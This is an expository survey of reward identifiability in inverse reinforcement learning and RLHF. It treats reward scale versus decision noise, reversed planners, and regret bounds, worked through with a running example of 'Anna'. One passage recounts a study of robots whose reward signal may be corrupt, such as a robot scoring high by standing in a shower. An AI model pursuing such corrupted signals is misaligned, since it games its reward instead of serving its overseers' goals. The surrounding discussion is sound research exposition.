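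But perhaps a noisy queue outside the bakery lowers her reward by 1 whether she goes in or not, and the left turn is sunny, which is worth 0.9 to her. These rewards produce exactly the same choices at the junction and in the bakery. If the bakery and its queue move, she will turn left 40% of the time, but the observer will still predict 10%. Nothing in the old data could have shown that this prediction would be wrong.

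Kang calls the anchor "a normalization, not a restriction". This is true when fitting observed behaviour, since an observer with an anchor can still reproduce any policy. But the anchor is a substantive assumption about what Anna wants when the observer makes predictions about a changed world.

Some anchors are more plausible than others. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026) of people who read fiction in instalments. The model's anchor is the assumption that stopping is worth zero from then on. That seems reasonable for someone who has lost interest, but less so for someone who leaves for a better serial, since the value of leaving then depends on what else is available. Lee, Sudhir and Wang used their estimates to compare pricing schemes and found that publishers do better by charging for the most gripping episodes and giving away the weaker ones.

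### Restricting what rewards can depend on

An observer can also assume that the reward function has a particular form with few unknowns. If only being at the bakery can matter to Anna, its reward must be 2.44, and the observer predicts a 10% chance that she turns left after the move. If only turning left can matter, its reward must be 2.20, and the observer predicts 90%. Both forms have one parameter and fit her behaviour at the junction perfectly, so the prediction depends on which form the observer chose before seeing any data.

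However, more data can refute a form of this type, which is an advantage over an anchor. If Anna mostly turns right at a second junction, where a similar bakery lies to the right, a general liking for left turns can't explain this.

A common restriction in machine learning is that rewards depend only on states, not on actions. This excludes the log-policy reward unless the agent chooses uniformly at random. It also settles Anna's case, because the two turns now have the same reward and the bakery must account for the difference between them. Cao and colleagues show that a reward on states can reproduce an observed policy only if a system of |S||A| equations in |S| unknowns has a solution, which it does not for most policies. When a solution exists, it is unique up to a constant if the environment connects the states closely enough. With deterministic transitions, we can check this by linking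 every two states that the agent can reach in one step from the same state. If the links join all the states into one group, the reward is determined up to a constant.

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Fu, Luo and Levine introduced in 2018, relies on this restriction. The method trains a classifier to tell an expert's moves from a learner's, while the learner is trained to make moves that the classifier mistakes for the expert's. Kang shows that if training succeeds perfectly and transitions are deterministic, the classifier's score for each move is log π(a | s), the log-policy reward. To separate the true reward from this score, the method splits the score into a reward for the state and a potential, and relies on this split being unique. Kang lists four conditions for uniqueness: the true reward must depend only on the state; transitions must be deterministic; the environment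 must connect the states suitably and the data must cover them; and training must reach its exact optimum.

The split can matter a great deal in practice. Rawat and Rust recount an experiment in which Fu and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to walk, then disabled two of its legs. An imitation method whose reward had absorbed the original body's dynamics failed completely, but with the reward from the adversarial method, the ant learned to crawl. A reward on states suits a walking robot because its task is to get somewhere. But shoppers care about what they pay and commuters about how far they walk, and Rawat and Rust note that economic applications rarely meet the conditions.

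### Finding the discount factor

Since the log-policy reward fits at every discount factor, the observer cannot learn anything about Anna's patience from her behaviour without restricting which rewards she could have. Economists do this with exclusion restrictions, which assume that some variable affects the agent's future but not her immediate reward. According to Rawat and Rust's summary, Abbring and Daljord (2020) showed that certain restrictions on rewards identify the discount factor under rational expectations.

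Suppose Anna sometimes takes another route, where a left turn leads to the same bakery but one street later. She turns left there 87.8% of the time. The log odds of turning left are 2.20 at the first junction and 1.98 at the second. If the turns themselves are worth nothing to her, these figures equal 2.44γ and 2.44γ², so dividing the second by the first gives γ = 0.9 without using the bakery's value.

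The estimate is sensitive to the restriction, though. If the second left turn is slightly prettier, by an amount worth 0.1, the log-odds there rise to 2.08 and the observer infers a discount factor of 0.95. A reward ten steps away then appears to keep 57% of its value to Anna, when it really keeps 35%.

A weaker restriction may leave more than one answer. Suppose the observer knows only that turning left has the same unknown reward at both junctions, and has learned the bakery's value of 2.44 from how often Anna walks past. Subtracting one log-odds from the other removes the unknown reward and leaves 2.44γ(1 − γ) = 0.22, which has two solutions, γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.1. If γ = 0.1, Anna hardly thinks ahead and simply likes turning left, which has a reward of 1.95. She would still turn left 85% of the time if the bakery moved. This is close to the log-policy explanation, and the anchor and exclusion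 restriction together don't rule it out.

All of this assumes that Anna discounts each further step by the same factor. Hyperbolic discounters do not, because they overweight the immediate present.

### Watching the agent in a second environment

An observer can watch Anna in a second setting instead of assuming more about her rewards. Cao and colleagues prove that this can determine the reward, using the identity log π(a | s) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − V(s), which holds in both settings with the same R. Subtracting one version from the other eliminates the reward and leaves a system of linear equations whose only unknowns are the values of the states in each setting. With ten states and three actions, the system has 30 equations for 20 unknowns.

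An observer who sees Anna both before and after the bakery moves finds that her log-odds of turning left fall from 2.20 to −2.20. Let Δ be her reward for the turn itself and B the bakery's reward. Then Δ + 0.9B = 2.20 and Δ − 0.9B = −2.20, so Δ = 0 and B = 2.44. No log-policy reward fits both periods. The observer had to see the move to explain it, but can now predict what she would do if the bakery moved again. For example, if it moved one street further along on the right, she would turn left about 12% of the time.

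A second discount factor works the same way. A colleague with Anna's tastes but less patience would turn left less often, and the observer could use the size of the difference to infer how much of the appeal of turning left lies in the future. The observer would need to know both discount factors and that the colleague shares Anna's tastes, which is a demanding requirement when the observer doesn't know what either of them wants.

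The two settings must also differ enough. Suppose the bakery stays on the left but is closed on a random 5% of mornings, when Anna finds only a plain street. She will now turn left 89% of the time if she cares about the bread, and still 90% if she only likes turning left. Separating these rates by two standard errors would take about 7,000 mornings in each setting. Cao and colleagues warn that small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward when the equations are nearly redundant. Rawat and Rust cite later work that bounds the error in terms of the angles between the transition laws of the two environments.

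The assumption that the reward stays the same also matters. The observer can partly check it, because the equations have no solution if no single reward could produce both policies. But a single reward may happen to fit both policies even when the reward has changed. If Anna tires of bread in the same week that the bakery moves, the equations may still have a solution, and it will be wrong.

A deadline can serve the same purpose as a second environment. At the last step, the agent has no later steps to plan for, so her choices directly show which immediate rewards she prefers. Her earlier choices depend on both those preferences and her planning. Cao and colleagues prove that an observer who knows how much the final state is worth can use this difference to recover the reward up to a constant, provided the agent's actions lead to varied enough paths and the reward doesn't change over time.

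### Priors for simple rewards

If the reward may change over time, the ambiguity returns in full, with a free number for every state at every step. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) reduces it with priors that favour simple rewards, selecting the simplest reward that reproduces the observed policy.

One of Shehab and colleagues' priors favours the reward that changes least often. As a deadline approaches, an agent behaves differently from step to step even if its wants are constant, so the log-policy reward changes at almost every step and scores badly. The algorithm works backwards from the end, extending each interval for as long as a single reward can explain the behaviour in it and starting a new interval when none can. Shehab and colleagues prove that this finds the smallest possible number of changes.

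The algorithm was tested on a 5 × 5 grid over 50 steps, with five changes of reward at random times. Given the exact policy, it found all five changes in each of ten trials. Given only sampled trajectories, it needed 8 million of them to do the same. It found 3.5 changes on average from a million trajectories and 1.1 from 200,000, and it never found more than five. With too little data, the algorithm therefore infers fewer changes than occurred. This is probably better than inferring too many, but a person whose tastes drift slowly would appear to change her mind in a few abrupt jumps.

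The other prior assumes that the reward at every step is a mixture of a few fixed features, which the method must learn. In the test, the agent's wants shifted between getting home and finding water. Shehab and colleagues learned the reward in an open grid and used it to predict behaviour in two altered grids, one with barriers and one with "sticky" squares that are hard to leave. They scored each prediction by the log-likelihood it gave to the agent's actual paths, so scores closer to zero are better.

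| Basis of the prediction | Grid with barriers | Grid with sticky squares |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1.2495 | −1.2223 |
| Reward learned with the few-features prior | −1.2516 | −1.2438 |
| Old policy, unchanged | −1.2851 | −1.3021 |
| Reward whose weights follow a random walk | −1.3546 | −1.2778 |
| Maximum entropy with one constant reward | −1.3236 | −1.3279 |

The log-policy reward predicts the old policy in any environment, so the row for the unchanged policy shows how well that reward would have done. The few-features prior closed 94% of the performance gap between the unchanged policy and the true reward in the grid with barriers, and 73% in the sticky grid. The constant-reward method did worse than the unchanged policy in both grids, and the random-walk method did worse in one, so inferring a reward on the wrong assumptions can be worse than keeping the old policy.

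The test favours the prior because Shehab and colleagues built the true reward from two features. They also supplied the exact policy instead of a finite record of behaviour. The test leaves open how well the method would work with real people, whose wants may not reduce to a few features.

### Predictions that need no remedy

Some predictions are the same for every reward in the family. Suppose the council puts a toll on the left turn, which lowers Anna's reward for turning left by 1. Under her true rewards, turning left is now worth 1.20 and turning right 0, so she turns left 77% of the time. Under the log-policy reward, the two turns are worth −1.11 and −2.30, which also gives 77%. In general, if two rewards differ by a potential, adding the same known amount to both leaves that difference unchanged, so they still produce the same policy.

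The toll also has the same effect on Anna's welfare under either reward, lowering the value of the junction by 0.84. She loses less than the full 1 because she can turn right instead. An observer can also predict what happens when an option disappears, since the remaining rewards still differ by a potential. The two rewards give different predictions when the change affects where actions lead, as the bakery's move did, or how much the agent discounts the future.

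Rawat and Rust credit results of this kind to Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) and to more recent work, and quote the assessment that these results are a "call for caution while leaving room for optimism". An observer who only wants to know the effect of a toll can therefore skip the anchors and exclusion restrictions, and does not need to determine whether Anna likes the sunny side of the street.

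When the environment itself changes, researchers still depend on strong assumptions that are hard to verify, according to the survey's August 2026 assessment. Its example is a self-driving car that learns its rewards from city traffic. If the method doesn't separate what drivers want from how city traffic behaves, the car may do well in the city and badly in the countryside. However, models with good assumptions can pass demanding tests. Rawat and Rust point to field experiments in which researchers fitted a model to the control group alone and accurately predicted how the treatment group would respond.

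Even the toll calculation assumes that the observer knows how much a euro is worth to Anna in units of τ, the spread of her whims. The 77% is meaningless without this conversion, because the council sets the toll in money while Anna's rewards are in units of τ.

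## Reward size and decision noise that cannot be told apart

If the council tries several tolls, an observer can work out what a euro is worth to Anna, in units of her decision noise τ, from how quickly her left turns become less frequent as the toll rises. But no toll will reveal τ itself, because if Anna wanted everything, including money, ten times as much and chose with ten times the noise, she would respond to every toll in exactly the same way.

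### What choices reveal about size

When a noisily rational agent chooses between options A and B, the log-odds of choosing A equal the reward difference divided by the noise parameter τ. If Anna chooses A 73% of the time, the log-odds are about 1. A reward difference of 1 with τ = 1 fits this, and so does a difference of 10 with τ = 10.

Anna picks the worse option 27% of the time whether the difference and τ are both 0.01 or both 100. In the first case, she hardly cares which option she gets but is precise enough to pick the slightly better one most of the time. In the second, she cares a great deal but chooses carelessly. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, describe the same two explanations for players of a game, who may be highly rational with little at stake or highly irrational with a lot at stake.

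Reward size and decision noise still can't be told apart when the agent plans ahead. If we multiply every reward and τ by 10 in the soft Bellman equation, every Q and V also grows tenfold, and exp(Q/τ) stays the same. This is true in every environment and at every discount factor, so observing the agent in a second environment, which let us detect potential shaping, can't reveal a change of scale. We can also shrink the rewards and τ together towards zero. Rewards arbitrarily close to zero therefore fit Anna's choices perfectly, and the zero reward, which random tie-breaking had ruled out, returns as a limiting case.

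Noisy choices do reveal the relative sizes of preferences. If Anna picks soup over salad with log-odds of 1 and salad over stew with log-odds of 2, the difference in utility between salad and stew is twice that between soup and salad. *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (2026) shows that a moderator who gives players recommendations can learn their utilities up to scale if the players choose noisily, but this becomes impossible as they approach perfect rationality.

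### A prior on each unknown

Suppose an observer thinks the reward difference is equally likely to be 1 or 10, and that τ is 1 with probability 80% and 10 with probability 20%. Anna then chooses A 73 times out of 100.

| Reward difference | τ | Predicted share of A | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 40% | 80% |
| 10 | 10 | 73% | 10% | 20% |
| 1 | 10 | 52% | 10% | under 0.01% |
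| 10 | 1 | 99.995% | 40% | effectively 0 |

The choices rule out the two combinations with the wrong ratio. The remaining two keep their prior odds of 4 to 1, so the observer's posterior mean for the reward difference is 2.8. If the observer had instead given τ = 10 a prior probability of 80%, the posterior mean would have been 8.2.

If the reward difference and the decision noise τ can each take any positive value, the pairs that fit the data equally well form a line, and where the estimate falls on it depends on both priors. Suppose both priors are bell curves on a logarithmic scale. The prior for the reward difference is centred on 1 with a standard deviation of a factor of 10, and the prior for τ is centred on 10 with a standard deviation of a factor of about 3. Once the data have established that the two quantities are equal, the estimate for both is 6.3. Swapping the two standard deviations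 changes it to 1.6, because the estimate falls closer to the centre of the narrower prior. In both cases, the remaining uncertainty is a standard deviation of a factor of 2.8, even with unlimited data.

Some common priors fail here. A Laplacian prior, which penalises large rewards, works well enough when τ is fixed. But if τ is free and has a flat prior, shrinking the reward and τ together always lowers the penalty without changing the fit. A search for the single most probable explanation therefore pushes both towards zero.

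### Comparing groups of people

Economists usually handle this problem by fixing the scale of the decision noise at a standard value. Each estimated weight is then the true weight divided by τ, the actual noise scale. This matters only when they compare people whose τ differs.

Two hypothetical groups of commuters have identical tastes. A euro on the fare is worth −1 to them and ten minutes saved is worth 2. One group fills in a survey at home with decision noise τ = 1, and the other fills it in on a crowded platform with τ = 2. An analyst who sets τ = 1 for both will estimate −1 and 2 for the first group but −0.5 and 1 for the second. The platform group then looks half as sensitive to price, so the railway might conclude that it can safely raise their fares. But if the noise came from the platform rather than the commuters, the same fare rise would lose as many passengers from one group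 as from the other.

Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere warned in 1993 that differences in noise can be mistaken for differences in taste in this way, and proposed a test. The analyst first checks whether a single factor relates all the weights in one group to those in the other. In the example, both estimates for the platform group are half those for the home group, so a single factor does relate them. Dividing one weight by another within each group also removes τ, and shows that both groups are willing to pay two euros to save ten minutes.

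Some researchers have argued that much of the apparent variety in consumers' tastes arises because some people choose more randomly than others. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* combines this explanation with real differences in taste and compares the combined model with simpler ones on ten data sets. But no data set can show that a common factor is due to noise. Commuters who cared half as much about both time and money would produce the same estimates as commuters who chose more carelessly, so calling the factor "noise" is a decision about how to describe them.

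### Blind inverse game theory

Virk and colleagues ask what else an observer needs to recover both reward and temperature. They study two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Each player responds noisily to how the other actually plays, with the same τ for both. This is called a quantal response equilibrium. The payoff is a weighted sum of known features of the two players' actions, with unknown weights θ.

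Taking logarithms of the choice probabilities, and comparing each action with a reference action, gives a set of linear equations:

Xθ = τy

Here y lists the log-odds of the actions and X describes how the features change between actions, given how the opponent plays. If θ and τ solve the equations, so do 10θ and 10τ. Virk and colleagues therefore assume that the length of θ (the square root of the sum of its squared weights) is a known number C. They prove that this assumption determines θ and τ uniquely if and only if two conditions hold.

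- X has full column rank, meaning that no change in the weights leaves all the equations unaffected. Without this, the observer can't separate the features from each other, whatever the temperature.
- The players do not choose all their actions equally often. Uniform play gives a ratio θ/τ of zero, and no assumption about length can divide that into a reward and a temperature.

Their estimator counts how often each action occurs, finds θ/τ by least squares, and rescales the result to length C. If θ/τ comes out as (3, 4), its length is 5. With C = 1, the estimated temperature is 0.2 and the weights are (0.6, 0.8). If the true length is 10, the temperature should be 2 and the weights (6, 8). A wrong C therefore distorts the temperature and the size of the reward by the same factor, but preserves the direction of θ and so the relative importance of the features. Virk and colleagues confirmed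 this in simulations with values of C from a tenth to ten times the true length.

The errors in both θ and τ shrink in proportion to N^(−1/2), where N is the number of observed plays, so halving them takes four times as much data. When the rank condition fails, the method returns a set of possible answers instead of one.

Virk and colleagues also compared their method with one that assumes a temperature. The true temperature was 2, the true θ had a length of 1, and each method used 10,000 plays.

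| Method | Assumed temperature | Average error in θ |
|---|---|---|
| Blind estimator | none | 0.12 |
| Standard method | 2 (correct) | 0.14 |
| Standard method | 1 | 0.50 |
| Standard method | 4 | 1.04 |

Virk and colleagues take this as evidence that the blind method is needed when the temperature is unknown. But assuming a temperature of 1 halves the estimated weights, which produces an error of 0.5 on its own, and assuming 4 doubles them, which produces an error of 1. So nearly all the error in the last two rows comes from scale. The blind estimator avoids this error because it received the correct length of θ. It therefore assumes how strong people's preferences are instead of how carefully they choose, and it is not obvious that anyone knows the strength of those preferences better.

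### When the scale matters

An observer who only wants to rank Anna's options or find the best one for her can treat the scale as an arbitrary choice of units.

The scale matters when someone weighs her preferences against something else, such as the effort of helping her. If her deviations are errors, a helper who prevented them would add 0.0027 to her reward per choice when the reward difference is 0.01, and 27 when it is 100. The helper can't tell from her choices which of these gains to compare with the effort.

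The value of τ also matters when we add up preferences across people. Anna and her colleague Ben have to share a pizza. She picks mushroom over olive 73% of the time, and he picks olive over mushroom 62% of the time. Their log-odds are 1 and 0.5, so if they have the same τ, mushroom gives them more reward in total. But if Anna's τ is 1 and Ben's is 3, olive is worth 1.5 more than mushroom to him, while mushroom is worth only 1 more than olive to her, so they should order olive. Setting everyone's τ to 1 therefore affects how much each person's preferences count, and it gives careless people less weight.

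Asking people to rate their preferences moves the problem to how they use the rating scale. *PEBS* (2026) notes that people who score answers from 0 to 100 use the scale differently, and that pooling their scores produces a model of an average rater who matches no actual rater. It therefore estimates a separate correction for each rater and shrinks it towards the group.

These questions come up in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to train language models. Annotators compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developers then train the language model to earn high reward. The usual choice model is noisy rationality with τ = 1. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that training also subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model, so the size of the reward determines how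 far the model moves. When the strength of the penalty, κ, is 0.5 and two answers start out equally likely, a reward difference of 1 leads the trained model to give the better answer 88% of the time. If the same preference had been inferred as a difference of 2, the figure would be 98%.

Developers can adjust κ to correct an error in the overall scale of the reward, but a single κ can't correct for noise that varies by topic. If annotators pay less attention to long legal answers than to jokes, the reward model learns too small a gap between good and bad legal answers relative to the gap between good and bad jokes.

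If several annotators share the same tastes, their choices show how noisy they are relative to each other, but this inference fails if their tastes differ. *Relatively Rational* (Yamagata et al.) uses it to estimate ratios of rationality without calibration data. For example, if Anna and Ben preferred mushroom by the same amount, but Anna chose it 73% of the time and Ben 62%, Ben's τ would have to be twice Anna's.

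In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) instead model an annotator's rationality as a function of characteristics such as age, and learn it together with a shared reward. The function can be negative for annotators who tend to pick the worse answer. Part of the function has to be fixed in advance, because otherwise doubling everyone's rationality and halving every reward would fit the data equally well.

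An absolute judgement can also set the scale. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, give each answer an average reward r and a spread s, which represents disagreement between annotators. Doubling every r and s would predict the same comparisons, so Fang and colleagues add two labels per answer, which record whether it clears a low threshold and a high one. For example, the threshold for "acceptable" could be 0 and the threshold for "good" could be 1. If 84% of people find an answer at least acceptable and 50% find it good, then r = 1 and s = 1. If only 69% find it at least acceptable and 50% still find it good, r is still 1 but s is 2.

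This works if people agree on what "acceptable" and "good" mean. Fang and colleagues had no such labels for their four real data sets, so they generated them from the scores of other reward models or of language models acting as judges. The method improved predictions on those data sets, but the unit of reward came from the scoring model, not the annotators.

### Measuring the noise separately

Another approach is to measure how noisily someone chooses in a task where the observer already knows the reward. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) tested this with simulated people moving around a grid of coloured squares. In a calibration phase, each person pursued four rewards that the researchers had chosen and gave five pieces of feedback on each. The researchers found the rationality level that best explained this feedback,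 then used that level to infer an unknown reward from five more pieces of feedback.

When the simulated people were very noisy, this did much better than the usual default of τ = 1, and about as well as knowing the true noise level. The experiment used only 1,000 candidate rewards, so rescaling the reward couldn't fully compensate for a wrong temperature, and the error affected which reward was inferred as well as its size.

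Overestimating rationality did more harm than underestimating it. An observer who assumes Anna is very precise treats her slips as strong evidence of her preferences. If she once picks the worse of two options that differ by 1, the true reward gives that choice a probability of 27% if the observer assumes τ = 1, but 0.005% if τ = 0.1. If the observer assumes too much noise and Anna never errs, the true reward remains among those that fit best, and the observer is only less confident than necessary. Ghosal and colleagues recommend erring on the side of underestimating rationality.

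They also simulated people with systematic biases, which no temperature describes exactly. Fitting a temperature helped when the simulated people were short-sighted, but not when they overestimated the chance of good outcomes. The best temperature for the optimistic people varied from one reward to another, so the temperature learned in calibration did not carry over.

Noise also varies with the kind of feedback. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) treats six kinds, including ratings, corrections and demonstrations, as choices guided by the same reward. An observer can then pool them but must decide how far to trust each, since people may be much better at answering questions than at giving demonstrations. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations convey more about the reward than comparisons do when people are precise, but less when people are noisy, even if the noise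 level is the same for both.

Ghosal and colleagues tested seven volunteers and made demonstrations hard by using controls that sometimes slipped. Fitting the temperature improved what the program learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which the volunteers answered almost perfectly. The gain was particularly large when the program could choose which kind of feedback to request. The study was small and used only one grid, and Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that it is often hard to make someone pursue a reward that isn't their own.

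Calibration also requires the noise to stay the same in later choices. If Anna plays for points that a researcher has assigned, the observer learns her temperature in points. But she may take more care over things that matter to her, and the observer can't tell from her later choices how many points her lunch is worth.

Later work makes finer estimates. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) treats an annotator's temperature as a sign of commitment, which employers can influence through pay and check with questions whose answers they already know. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) gives each comparison its own rationality level, based on how reliable the answer is likely to be. That reliability has to be judged using information other than the choices, because if every comparison had a free temperature, any reward that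 ranks the options correctly would fit.

Response times offer another kind of evidence, since people tend to decide quickly when they have a strong preference. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) finds that response times add the most information in these cases, where choices are so one-sided that they reveal little about the strength of the preference. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) reports clear improvements over using choices alone on image-preference benchmarks.

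These methods often rely on a diffusion model from psychology, in which evidence for an option builds up at a rate set by the strength of the preference until it reaches a threshold set by the person's caution. In the standard version, a person with one combination of strength and caution chooses an option 73% of the time and takes 0.9 seconds on average. Halving the strength and doubling the caution leaves the 73% unchanged but raises the average time to 3.7 seconds. Response times can therefore be used to distinguish a weak preference held by a careful person from a stronger one held by a hasty person. But the model fixes the noise in the evidence at 1 by convention. Multiplying the strength, caution and noise by the same number changes neither the choices nor the times, so comparing people still requires assuming that their evidence is equally noisy.

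Response times can also test whether the more frequent choice is the preferred one. Anna may choose A 73% of the time because she usually likes it slightly better, but occasionally want B so much that B is worth more to her on average. According to *Time will tell* (2018), such strong urges would make her choices of B unusually fast. If they are not much faster than her choices of A, an observer can conclude that she prefers A without assuming a particular distribution for the noise. This shows only which option she prefers, and *ResponseRank* (2025) cautions that the link between response time and strength of preference has its own complications.

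## Reversed or absent preferences when the planner is unknown

Multiplying Anna's rewards and her decision noise (the temperature τ) by the same positive number leaves her choices unchanged. Multiplying both by −1 does too, if the observer allows τ to be negative. An agent with a negative temperature is more likely to choose options it values less. Most methods exclude such agents by requiring τ to be positive. Without this requirement, the observer could not tell from Anna's choices whether she wants what she chooses or the opposite.

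In a 2018 NeurIPS paper, Armstrong and Mindermann drop this requirement and every other restriction on the planner. They conclude that an observer could then infer nothing about what a person wants, even from complete knowledge of the person's behaviour. They also argue that favouring simple explanations, the usual remedy when too many theories fit the data, doesn't solve the problem.

### A planner for every reward

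The observer in their argument also knows the environment. Policies are deterministic and rewards lie between −1 and 1. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy π if p(R) = π. Theorem 1 has two parts:

- For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π.
- For every planner p and every policy π that p can produce, there is a reward function R with p(R) = π.

To prove the first part, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. The second part follows from the definition of a planner being able to produce a policy. So behaviour rules out no reward functions, and it rules out a planner only if the planner could never produce it.

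Suppose Anna watches television on weekday evenings and runs on Saturday evenings. With two states (weekday and Saturday) and two actions (watching television and running), there are four possible policies. A planner assigns one of these policies to each reward function, so if the observer considers N reward functions, there are 4^N planners. For any reward function, a quarter of the planners produce Anna's behaviour. An observer who thinks all planners are equally likely therefore gives her behaviour a likelihood of 1/4 under every reward function, and learns nothing about what she wants.

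### Three degenerate pairs and a reversal

Armstrong and Mindermann build three degenerate pairs directly from the policy.

The indifferent planner, p_π, returns π for every reward function. They pair it with a reward of zero everywhere.

The greedy planner, p_g, takes the action with the highest immediate reward in each state. One degenerate solution pairs it with the reward function R_π, which gives 1 for doing what the person does and 0 for anything else.

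The anti-greedy planner, −p_g, takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. Its paired reward function, −R_π, gives −1 for doing what the person does and 0 for anything else.

A friend of Anna's would probably offer a different explanation: she would like to run every evening, but after work she is too tired and turns on the television. This pair has a reversal too. For any planner p, Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative planner −p by

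−p(R) = p(−R)

Therefore −p(−R) = p(R) = π, so if (p, R) is compatible with the behaviour, (−p, −R) is too. If the friend's explanation is reversed, Anna dislikes running. On Saturdays she is rested and picks what she likes least, and on weekdays she is too tired to do so.

The table lists all five explanations and their rewards; the numbers for the friend's version are invented. The last column shows what someone would arrange for Anna if they believed the explanation and wanted to maximise her reward.

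| Explanation | Weekday: TV, run | Saturday: TV, run | Best evenings for Anna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants nothing | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Any |
| Wants to do exactly what she does | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | TV on weekdays, a run on Saturdays |
| Wants to avoid exactly what she does | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | A run on weekdays, TV on Saturdays |
| Likes running but is tired after work | 0.2, 1 | 0.2, 1 | Always a run |
| Dislikes running but is perverse when rested | −0.2, −1 | −0.2, −1 | Always TV |

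The explanations agree perfectly about what Anna does, yet between them they recommend every policy there is.

In one-step noisy choice, the reversed planner is a planner with a negative temperature. If p chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(R(a)/τ), then −p chooses it with probability proportional to exp(−R(a)/τ), which equals exp(R(a)/(−τ)). If running is worth 1 to Anna, television is worth 0 and τ = 1, she runs 73% of the time. If running is worth −1 and τ = −1, she still runs 73% of the time, because the exponent for running is 1 in both cases. The same holds when the agent plans ahead, because changing the signs of both R and τ in the soft Bellman equation changes the sign of every Q and V, which leaves Q/τ unchanged.

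This is why the canteen's new recipe couldn't expose a reversal, and no other change of environment could either.

### How much a helper can lose

The regret of a policy π under a reward function R is the reward it forgoes, compared with the best policy, from a starting state s:

Reg(π, R)(s) = V*_R(s) − V^π_R(s)

V*_R(s) is the highest total reward that any policy can get, and V^π_R(s) is the total that π gets. Armstrong and Mindermann take over a bound on regret from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*:

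max_R Reg(π, R)(s) ≥ ½ max_{π′, R} Reg(π′, R)(s)

Whatever policy a helper follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the greatest regret possible for any policy under any reward function.

The proof pairs each reward function R with its negative, −R. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy can get under R. A policy that gets G under R gets −G under −R, where the best possible total is −m. Its regret is therefore M − G under R and G − m under −R. These add up to M − m for every policy, so at least one of them must be at least half of M − m. Since M − m is the regret of the worst policy under R, choosing the R that makes it largest gives the bound.

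Suppose a helper must choose Anna's activity for one evening, and either running is worth 1 and television −1, or the reverse. If the helper picks running, the regret is 0 in the first case and 2 in the second. Tossing a coin gives an expected regret of 1 in both cases, which meets the bound exactly. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves a similar result for regret as a share of the attainable value. In its example, an agent moves between two states, only one of which has value, and nobody knows which. The agent can do no better than alternate between them, which loses half of the attainable value in either case.

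Everitt and colleagues studied robots whose reward signal may be corrupt. In one of their examples, a robot gets a high signal when it stands in the shower. If the shower corrupts the signal, the robot should leave. But if it leaves to bake cakes, the signal from baking may be the corrupt one.

Assuming that errors are rare may not help. Everitt and colleagues also consider robots built with the knowledge that at most two states give a false signal and that high rewards are common. They construct cases where a robot that reasons correctly about corruption still has an average regret of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With ten such states, this is 0.9 out of a possible 1, because the robot can't identify which few signals are false. By analogy, an observer who assumes only that Anna rarely makes mistakes could still be wrong about the choices that matter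 most.

These bounds all concern the worst case. A Bayesian helper would instead average over explanations, as Ramachandran and Amir recommend. But if R and −R are equally likely, the average reward is ½R + ½(−R) = 0, so the helper's best estimate is again the zero reward, even if the helper is certain that Anna has strong preferences. The five rewards in the table also average to zero.

If the probability of R is q, the average is (2q − 1)R. At q = 51%, this is 0.02R, and the policy that maximises R also maximises it. A slight lean towards R is therefore enough to decide what to do for Anna if acting takes no effort. But the expected benefit is only 2% of what it would be if R were certain, so even a little effort could outweigh it.

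### Simplicity as a prior

Machine learning has many results of this kind, called "no free lunch" theorems. If every conceivable pattern is equally likely, past data give no information about the next case. Researchers usually avoid this problem by assuming that simple patterns are more likely than complicated ones, which is a version of Occam's razor. The main claim of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper is that this assumption does not solve the problem for preferences.

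They measure the simplicity of an object x by its Kolmogorov complexity K_L(x), the length of the shortest program in the computer language L that outputs x. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity, because a short loop prints them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program that prints it is much shorter than the list of results. The matching prior gives x a probability proportional to 2^(−K_L(x)), so each extra bit of complexity halves the probability.

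The result depends on the language. In a sufficiently odd one, the symbol 0 might stand for Anna's true planner and reward, while every other pair required an enormous program. To exclude such languages, Armstrong and Mindermann list four operations that turn any compatible pair (p, R) into another:

1. Compute π = p(R), then build the planner that always returns π and attach a reward of zero.
2. Compute π, then build R_π and attach the greedy planner.
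3. Carry out operation 2, then put a minus sign in front of both parts.
4. Put a minus sign in front of both parts of the original pair.

A language is c-reasonable if none of these operations increases the complexity of a pair by more than c bits. The paper gives good reasons to think that ordinary languages are c-reasonable for some modest c. The greedy planner, for example, needs little more than a loop that compares each action with the best one so far.

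**Proposition 7.** In a c-reasonable language, all three degenerate pairs are within c bits of the simplest pair compatible with the policy. This is because Operations 1 to 3 turn that simplest pair into the three degenerate pairs, and each operation adds at most c bits.

**Proposition 8.** In a c-reasonable language, the complexities of (p, R) and (−p, −R) differ by at most c bits, because Operation 4 turns each pair into the other.

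Changing the measure of simplicity does little to help. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that Proposition 7 still holds if long running times also count against a program. This is immediate for the indifferent planner, which takes no longer to run than the policy. For the greedy and anti-greedy pairs, the proof also assumes that planners can access the reward function's code. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward doesn't work either, since each degenerate pair has one trivial part.

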